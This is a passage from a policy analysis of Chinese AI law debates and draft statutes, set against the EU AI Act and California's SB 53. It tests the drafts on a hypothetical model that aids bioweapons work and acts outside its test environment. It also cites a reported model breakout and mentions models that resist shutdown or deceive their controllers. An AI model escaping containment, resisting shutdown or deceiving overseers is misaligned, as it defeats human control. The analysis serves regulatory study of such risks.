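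The disagreement between Weng and Sun is easier to settle if a law can treat different kinds of AI differently. Worst-case planning is expensive and makes sense for a small number of very capable models. For nearly everything else, it is reasonable to match the regulatory tool to the task.

### The case for a comprehensive law

Support for a general AI law was widespread in 2024. The 2024 collection's editors wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream view among scholars. Its contributors mostly argued about what the law should contain.

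Zhou Hui's argument is the most directly relevant to extreme risks. He wrote that existing AI rules rank low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and what regulators can do under them. He argued that a general law should set common safety measures and add special provisions for high-risk AI and the development of foundation models.

Cheng Ying, one of the CUPL drafters, added that companies had told researchers they couldn't easily separate legal duties from ethical ones, or tell how the assessment of a model relates to an ethics review of the same project. Cheng wanted the law to settle on one system of assessment and review. This could save money and improve safety, because one thorough test for dangerous capabilities does more for safety than several overlapping reviews that leave them out.

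Quan Heng, the Shanghai delegate who proposed an AI law to the legislature in 2025, pointed to gaps between existing laws. According to the summary in Geopolitechs, Quan argued that national statutes such as the Data Security Law each deal with one component of AI, and that local regulations can't easily govern technology that operates across regions.

In the same collection, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law responded to the objection that AI is changing too fast for a statute by arguing that a law doesn't have to settle every question. Even China's Civil Code, which covers a far older subject, leaves many gaps. An AI law could state what people already agree on and leave disputed matters, such as who owns data, to later laws.

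This is a good answer for most subjects, but it could leave extreme risks largely unaddressed. Lawmakers tend to leave technical or disputed questions open, and the tests and thresholds for dangerous models are both technical and disputed. A law written this way could contain firm rules on labels and user rights but only a sentence on loss of control. The gap would matter less if the law named a body to fill it and set a deadline.

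Zhang Linghan continued to defend a general law after the State Council dropped the draft from its plan in 2025. In the May 2025 commentary, Zhang denied that the government had retreated and argued that basic questions about AI's legal status, governance and liability still need a unified law, even if narrower laws on data or particular industries are also passed (Geopolitechs translation). Zhang added that some Chinese laws, including one on noise pollution, had passed under titles different from those in the plans, so observers should look at what a bill would do rather than wait for one titled "AI Law".

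A year later, Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, praised Chinese regulators for responding quickly and narrowly, without such a law, when particular uses of AI began to cause tangible social concern. The two positions are compatible, since one describes China's record and the other what it still lacks. But a regulator that waits for tangible concern will act only after the first incident, which is acceptable for a deepfake scandal but not for an AI-assisted epidemic.

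### The case for waiting

Opponents of early legislation gained support in the spring of 2026. Two articles in state media in April argued that conditions were not yet right for a unified law. That month, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on a journal article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex found both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy in Wang's article. The commission works on bills for the Standing Committee, so its officials' preferences probably matter more than most professors'.

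Legal scholars had already made a similar case. Ding Xiaodong argued in 2024 that China should first meet practical needs with rules for particular fields and uses, and consider a unified law later. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes Ding as preferring adaptive regulation to a rushed general law. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life was "unrealistic and potentially stifling".

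Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS law researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in Legal Daily in July 2026. Zhi would start with separate laws for separate fields and pass a unified law when conditions allow, for three reasons. Small, fast and flexible rules have already dealt with real problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition. AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them might end up as a set of empty principles. Lawmakers can also learn from court cases and local experiments before writing a national law.

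Zhi also named three conditions for moving to a unified law. Lawmakers would need to understand the inherent patterns of AI's development, its uses and industrial practice, and how existing rules and supervision work. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gives no way to tell when lawmakers know enough, so a government could wait for decades without formally rejecting the law. The first condition is especially hard to meet because the patterns may change with each generation of models.

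The wait might be long in any case. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) favours "moving fast in small steps" and suggests that the wider effects of a new thing may become visible only after about ten years, which would be around 2032 if counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A decade of evidence could well produce a better law on copyright or employment, but the catastrophe that a law on extreme risks is meant to prevent might happen during that decade.

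Zhi's confidence in the existing rules is partly justified, because regulators enforce them. Geopolitechs reported that in June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator opened formal investigations into three companies that had put their generative AI services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. But the typical violations in that campaign were voice cloning without consent, guides to exposing people's private information, and pornographic or violent images. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that China's AI governance benefits from tools developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. That origin explains why regulators are good at finding banned content but have little practice testing whether a model will shut down when ordered to.

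### What scholars take from the EU AI Act

Both sides in this debate cite the European Union's AI Act. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, see it mainly as a warning. In *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation", 2024), they caution against "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), or treating everything as a matter of *anquan* (safety and security). They argue that if every feature of AI counts as a threat, companies and researchers will hold back, and China could fall behind. They also accept that weak controls could allow systemic risks with irreversible consequences, so they want a law that mainly promotes development but sets clear minimum safety requirements.

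Their warning is more useful for controlling extreme risks than it may seem. The latest AI Safety Governance Framework lists foreign export controls alongside self-replicating models as *anquan* problems. An agency responsible for every such problem could easily spend its time on the politically urgent ones. A narrower definition of *anquan* would leave it more time for the few risks that could kill many people.

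Xu and Zhang attribute the EU AI Act's strictness to Europe's position in the market. European customers mostly use AI from foreign companies, so strict rules burden Europe's own industry less and give the EU influence over producers abroad. They argue that China, which is trying to catch up with the United States as a producer, shouldn't copy Europe's order of priorities.

They also criticise the Act's design. Its risk tiers are static, so a self-driving car would keep its high-risk label even after the technology became much safer. Its ban on subliminal manipulation, read strictly, might cover ordinary shopping recommendations. And companies that test products under relaxed rules in a regulatory sandbox could use their greater knowledge to shape the rules in their favour.

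Xu and Zhang also note that the European Commission considered and rejected a sector-by-sector approach. Europe needed one law because 27 countries might otherwise have passed conflicting ones, and negotiating a separate law for each sector would have taken too long. China has a single national legislature and can issue narrow rules quickly. Xu and Zhang therefore recommend a general law that contains only common principles, alongside detailed rules for each use. A national AI authority would set safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. These standards would suit extreme risks well because they depend on what a model can do and apply in every industry.

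However, their account of the Act concentrates on its four tiers and doesn't discuss its separate chapter on general-purpose models. Sun makes a similar omission in arguing that the Act focuses on where people use AI, doesn't make capability a primary basis for classification, and may therefore fail against systemic risks that cross several fields. This is a fair criticism of the four tiers, but the chapter on general-purpose models does use capability, and it adds duties for the most powerful models because their risks cross fields.

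Cheng noticed that chapter in the 2024 collection and drew a different lesson from it. The EU imposed most of its duties on high-risk AI and on general-purpose models with systemic risk, while an American executive order required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. Cheng concluded that China could also regulate a few systems closely and relax the rules for the rest. The comparison now holds only for the EU, because a later American order revoked the first in 2025, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes.

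Chinese scholars also borrow selectively. Yang Jianjun admired the Act's limits on facial recognition, and Han Xuzhi cited its exclusion of personal use. Xu and Zhang list its exemption for free and open-source AI. That exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the CUPL Scholars' Draft has no such exception. Lawmakers who want to learn from Europe about extreme risks would do better to copy that exception than the Act's four tiers.

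### Whether sector rules can come first

Zhi's approach is probably better for everyday harms. A health regulator knows more about diagnostic tools than a general AI office would, and it can correct a bad rule without amending a national law.

Extreme risks are different because they mostly come from models that belong to no single sector. Bengio and colleagues link them to "generalist" AI systems that can act on their own and pursue goals. One such model might serve a hospital, a bank and a newspaper. The regulators of those industries would check how well it reads scans, assesses loans and reports facts, but they would have no reason to check whether it can help someone make a nerve agent. The person asking for that help wouldn't be working in any of the three industries. A loss of control could begin in the developer's own laboratory, before any industry had used the model.

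Waiting wouldn't give lawmakers the experience they need with extreme risks, either. Courts will learn a lot about copyright and defamation from the cases they hear, but almost nothing about models that copy themselves, because companies that see such behaviour have no general duty to report it and there may be no victim who could sue. Waiting could itself keep Zhi's three conditions from being met for these risks.

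But Chinese "sector" rules aren't always divided by industry. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* describes them as layers of rules for different functions and uses, such as generating content, and reports that policymakers began to focus strongly on agents in 2026. The government could also treat the development of the most capable general-purpose models as a separate field. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds a foundation for this approach in existing duties to assess services before release, monitor them and respond quickly to risks. Regulators could extend these duties to more severe threats.

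Such an extension would need a new trigger, which would have to be computing power, dangerous test results or both. *Bounding the Black Box* observes that China classifies risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that few Chinese rules were aimed at frontier AI itself. A frontier rule would also need a higher legal rank than most AI rules have now, because a ministry can't create a permit requirement.

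A short State Council regulation could meet both needs. It might require developers to notify the government before very large training runs, test whether a model helps people build weapons or resists shutdown before using it even internally, and report any escape from a test environment. It could also let officials suspend work on a model that fails these tests. Zhi prefers small, fast rules like this, and the State Council could issue it without first settling the disputes over copyright or data ownership.

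Ordinary sector rules would still be useful as a second line of defence. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders could stop some attackers, whichever AI model had helped them. Strong security for power grids would work against both criminals and runaway AI agents. These rules protect the targets, so they still work when someone has downloaded a dangerous model and removed its safeguards.

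A comprehensive law would cover more subjects, but it wouldn't guarantee better protection than this. The CUPL Scholars' Draft, for example, covers copyright, liability, data and ethics but leaves powerful open models alone. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe should prefer a narrow regulation with a real test to a general law without one. The best argument for the general law is that it could give the regulation a firmer legal basis and heavier penalties.

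Scholars who want to wait could also say in advance what would convince them to stop waiting. For instance, they might agree that the State Council should act once a leading Chinese model gets out of a test environment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed one in August 2026, so that condition has already been met.

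## One dangerous model under each draft and under current rules

Suppose a Chinese company with 200 employees and 500 million yuan in annual revenue (about 70 million US dollars) trains a general-purpose model. It plans to publish the weights for free and offers no chatbot or paid service. Before release, its engineers find that the model gives serious help with making biological weapons. In another test, the model acts outside its test environment, though nobody is hurt. The managers still want to publish the weights, and the company is training the model further.

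This company has at least looked for the dangers. A company that skipped the tests could publish the same model without knowing it was dangerous. Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS team, wrote in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) ("Platform governance of safety risks from AI foundation models") that developers' own safety work can fall short because they lack the computing power for proper tests, find the risks hard to assess, or favour their own interests.

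### Whether the danger counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, offers a yardstick. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the final bill contained new and more specific definitions, including one of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

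- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The biological danger easily fits this definition, since a single attack with a pathogen could injure far more than 50 people. The breakout is also a listed cause, but someone would have to explain how such behaviour could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale. Business Today reports that a draft federal bill uses the same two figures and similar causes.

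Neither version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law nor the CUPL Scholars' Draft sets a comparable threshold. AI Safety in China mentions none in its summary of the Nanjing draft, and it is unclear whether the Zhejiang draft has one. The CUPL draft comes closest, because Article 63 requires departments to grade AI security incidents by factors such as the degree of harm and the scope of impact, and the departments could define those grades numerically.

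China already uses such numbers to classify other disasters. Under a 2007 State Council regulation, a workplace accident is in the top category if it causes at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan in direct losses (about 14 million US dollars). These thresholds apply only to harm that has already happened, whereas SB 53's definition covers foreseeable harm and so can apply to a model that is still in the laboratory. A Chinese threshold would also need to cover foreseeable harm to be useful in this case.

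A definition alone doesn't stop a release, and SB 53 doesn't let officials block one. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company of this size would be exempt from them in California too.

### Eight questions and their answers

The table uses version 1.0 of the Model Law, as translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and the CUPL text by Zhang and colleagues. "Silent" means the articles contain no rule on the point. For the Nanjing draft, "none reported" means AI Safety in China's summary mentions no such rule. The Zhejiang draft has no column because Caixin's public summary settles none of the eight questions.

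| Question | Current rules | CASS Model Law 1.0 | CUPL Scholars' Draft | Nanjing draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply before release? | Only ethics review and general laws | Yes (Art. 2) | Disputed: the draft covers development (Art. 2) but not research or free open-source AI (Art. 95) | Probably, since developers have duties (Arts. 29–36) |
| Who classifies the model? | At first, the company and its own ethics committee | The National AI Office, through the negative list (Art. 23); entries left to the office | "The State" (Art. 62); thresholds left to later rules | Art. 26 lists high-risk activities; who applies it is not established |
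| Does the company need a permit? | No | Only if the list covers the model (Art. 24) | Only if another law requires one (Art. 49) | None reported |
| Must it test for these dangers? | No | It must test and manage risks (Arts. 33, 38, 43); silent on both dangers | It must assess safety (Arts. 42, 77); silent on both dangers | Detail left to later rules |
| Can an authority halt training or release? | No clear power | Yes (Art. 54) | No clear power unless the company breaks the law | None reported |
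| Must the company report the breakout? | Only if it is a significant cybersecurity incident | Silent for a company that is only a developer (Art. 34) | Yes, if it is a "major" incident and Art. 95 doesn't apply (Art. 43) | None reported |
| Is there an open-source exemption? | No general one, but publishing weights needs no filing | No | Yes, from the whole law (Art. 95) | None reported |
| What is the highest fine for the company? | None specific to this conduct | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue (Art. 61); 4% for working without a permit (Art. 63) | None if exempt; otherwise 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Art. 82) | None reported |

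The Nanjing draft's ban on terrorist uses would apply to an attacker who used the model, but it is much less clear that the ban would stop the company from publishing it.

### How the model gets past the current rules

Chinese regulators have written targeted rules for specific technologies, uses and emerging risks, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. None of these rules addresses publishing dangerous model weights. The generative AI measures don't apply while the company keeps the model internal, and Zhu Yue's team wrote in *Science* that nobody has to file a model they publish on a site such as Hugging Face.

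The CAC's first draft of those measures also covered development, so it might have applied to the company earlier. In a 2025 paper on the balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules (*中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*), Kawashima Fujio of Kobe University describes the final text as a sharp turn towards innovation.

Ethics review is the most likely check today. The company's ethics committee would have to approve the project if it might pose ethical risks, and could suspend the work once test results showed that the risks had changed. If officials decided that the model could influence public opinion, outside experts would also have to do a second review. The company couldn't use the exception for filed services because it isn't filing anything. But a committee of the company that wants to publish would normally make the final decision.

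The Biosecurity Law, an older statute, may be more useful against the biological danger. Article 61 forbids people to help others develop or acquire biological weapons by any means. Officials could argue that a company breaks this ban if it publishes a model that it knows can give such help. The company would reply that it isn't helping anyone in particular and that the ban is meant for accomplices.

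Article 62 of the same law looks more promising because it requires State Council departments to list organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise them more closely. Officials could try to add AI models with certain biological abilities to the list, which might give them a statutory basis for acting before this release, even without an AI law. The list would not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment unless it also had those abilities.

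Courts can also sometimes act before harm occurs. The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026, which Mondaq reproduces, let people seek an order against someone who is about to use AI to violate their personality rights, if the damage would be hard to repair. In Chinese law these rights include life and health. But an applicant needs evidence of an imminent unlawful act that threatens their own rights, and outsiders wouldn't know about the test results. The procedure is much better suited to someone who has learned of a planned face-swapped video.

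### Free weights

The largest difference between the two older drafts is how they treat the company's plan to charge nothing.

Under the CASS Model Law, releasing the model for free wouldn't exempt the company, because Article 71 defines a provider as anyone who offers AI commercially, or who offers AI services to the public "regardless of whether it is for commercial purposes". Even if the company argued that a file of weights isn't a service, the law would still bind it as a developer, and version 1.0 has no open-source exemption. The company would therefore have to fix defects (Article 34), reduce risks (Article 38) and deal with threats to national security (Article 43). Publishing the weights after these test results would very probably breach these duties, even if the negative list didn't cover the model.

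Under the CUPL draft, the same release could fall outside the law. If the company charged 100 yuan per copy, it would have to assess the security risks before release and ensure that the model was safe. If it knew about a significant safety risk and did nothing, victims could seek punitive damages in serious cases. But if the company gave the model away and called it free and open-source AI, it could claim to be exempt from all of this. A developer with alarming test results might therefore face less legal risk by giving the model away than by selling it.

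Officials could answer that the exemption begins only on publication. Until the company releases the weights, the model isn't open-source and its development is still subject to the law. This is a reasonable reading of Article 95, and it would let officials inspect the company during training. The company could reply that it was doing scientific research, which the same article excludes. Even if officials won that argument, the law would stop applying once the public could download the model.

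The critical AI category wouldn't help much before release either. The wording of Article 50 suggests that a foundation model must reach a certain scale of use to qualify. If so, an unpublished model can't qualify while its weights can still be kept private. Deleting "scale of use" would solve that problem, but the drafters would also have to narrow Article 95.

Later versions of the Model Law are friendlier to open-source developers than version 1.0. Version 2.0's relief from liability requires proof of strict governance and safety measures, which the company in this case would struggle to provide because its own engineers had warned it. MLex reported that version 3.0's safe harbour concerns generative AI providers' liability for infringement. That might affect what victims could claim, but the company would still need a permit if the negative list covered the model.

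The Supreme Court's opinions let judges grant relief for free code modules with disclosed security risks. If judges extended this relief to a whole model, they could reward a company for announcing that its weights help with biological weapons, which would also tell attackers what to download. A judge could easily refuse, since the relief is discretionary and a trained model is more than a code module. Still, requiring disclosure makes sense for ordinary software because users can install a fix, and it works poorly for a model whose users may want the dangerous capability.

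### Who hears about the test results

If the negative list doesn't cover the model, officials would normally learn about it too late to stop its release under the CASS Model Law. The draft gives providers ten working days after launch to file, so the authority might read about the biological danger two weeks after the weights went online.

The breakout could also stay secret, because Article 34 requires only providers to report incidents to the government, and this company is still a developer. Publishing the weights could make it a provider, but the article doesn't clearly require it to report an earlier laboratory incident. Under version 3.0, an engineer could at least report the danger through the whistleblower channel.

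The CUPL draft would work better if the open-source exemption didn't apply. Article 77 requires developers to report safety results, and a company that had found both dangers could hardly leave them out. But the article sets no deadline, so a company could release the model before reporting them. Adding a sentence that requires the report at least 30 days before release would make the article far more useful.

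The company would also have to report the breakout under Article 43 if it were a "major" AI security incident. No article defines "major", and State Council departments would write the reporting procedure. If they judged seriousness only by damage, they would miss this incident, because nobody was hurt. They should include near misses, since a harmless breakout reveals failed controls while there is still time to repair them.

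Under current rules, whether regulators would learn of the incident depends on where the model went. If it entered another company's servers and the intrusion was significant, the network operator would normally have four hours to report it. If it only reached a different part of the developer's own network, the CAC might never find out.

SB 53 has a similar gap and might not cover the company's breakout. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If no one is hurt, the developer generally has to report only if the model used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

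### Who could stop the release

The CASS Model Law gives officials three ways to intervene, and the negative list is the strongest if it has the right entry. If the entry covered general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the company would know before it started training that it needed a permit. IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted waters* compares the Model Law with the EU's AI Act, which already uses a computing threshold for general-purpose models, and finds that the negative list simplifies the grading of risks. However, the list is simpler for a company only if its entries are precise.

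If the entry instead covers models that give substantial help with biological weapons, it describes the danger better, but the company may not learn that it needs a permit until after months of training. It would then have to stop and apply with a safety assessment that described the problem. Using both entries would be best, because computing power can serve as an early warning and test results can determine whether the model needs a permit.

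Most of the permit conditions in Article 25 concern the applicant's legal status, staff, internal systems, premises and funding. A well-run company could meet all of these with a very dangerous model. The exception is the requirement for "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. Officials could refuse a permit on this ground, since the company would lose control of the safeguards as soon as it published the weights. The article would be better if it explicitly required the authority to refuse a permit when the developer can't reduce a catastrophic risk enough.

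Article 52 also requires AI work that may affect national security to pass a security review, whether or not the model is on the negative list. The review decision is final. Work on a model that can help with biological weapons should qualify. But the review follows "relevant national regulations", so someone would have to write a procedure for AI models. The draft's general penalty clause covers only articles up to 51, so it sets no fine for a company that skips the review.

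If officials found out about the test results in time, Article 54 would be the quickest remedy. They could suspend both the training and the release if they believed these might cause harm. This standard is easy to meet and the order doesn't need a judge's approval, which helps when a company plans to publish within days. But officials could use the same power against a harmless model they disliked for political reasons.

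At the other extreme, the American draft bill reported by Business Today would allow the government to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent danger that passed the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Commerce Department officials who found such a danger would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. For weights that can't be recalled, a good compromise would be to let officials order a short suspension immediately and require a court to confirm it within a few days.

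The CUPL draft has no equivalent to Article 54. If the company sold the model, officials could say that it had failed to "ensure safety" under Article 77, order it to correct the violation and, in a serious case, suspend its business. These powers might work after the company announced a release date, but they would be harder to use against a training run, because the company could say it was still working on the safeguards.

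### What the company would have to pay

None of the possible fines is large compared with the harm, but they differ in ways that could affect the managers' decision.

Under the CASS Model Law, a company that trained a listed model without a permit would face a fine of up to 4% of its revenue, or 20 million yuan in this case. For a serious breach of its other duties, such as reducing known risks, the limit would be 50 million yuan. The company would therefore risk a smaller fine for avoiding the permit system than for neglecting its safeguards. But if the same conduct broke both rules, China's Administrative Penalty Law would require officials to apply the higher fine. For a company with 100 billion yuan in revenue, the limit would be 4 billion yuan for either violation.

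Under the CUPL draft, the highest fine for this company would also be 50 million yuan, because 5% of its turnover is only 25 million. In serious cases, officials could also use Article 82 to fine those directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each and bar them for a time from senior or AI security posts at relevant companies. For managers who overruled their engineers, these personal penalties are probably a stronger deterrent than a fine on the company.

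Current law has no fine designed for this release. The amended Cybersecurity Law carries tougher penalties (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2025), but they apply to breaches of existing cybersecurity duties, which don't include keeping dangerous weights private. If people died, prosecutors might try the Criminal Law's broad offence of endangering public security by dangerous means, though applying it to publishing a model would be new.

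Victims who sued under current law would have one advantage, the test report, which would show that the company knew about the danger. Judges assessing fault consider the potential risks and the precautions that were technically possible. According to Mondaq's summary of the Supreme Court's opinions, a court may draw an adverse inference when a party that holds key electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason. Although the company could hide the report from regulators before the release, keeping it from a court afterwards would be much harder.
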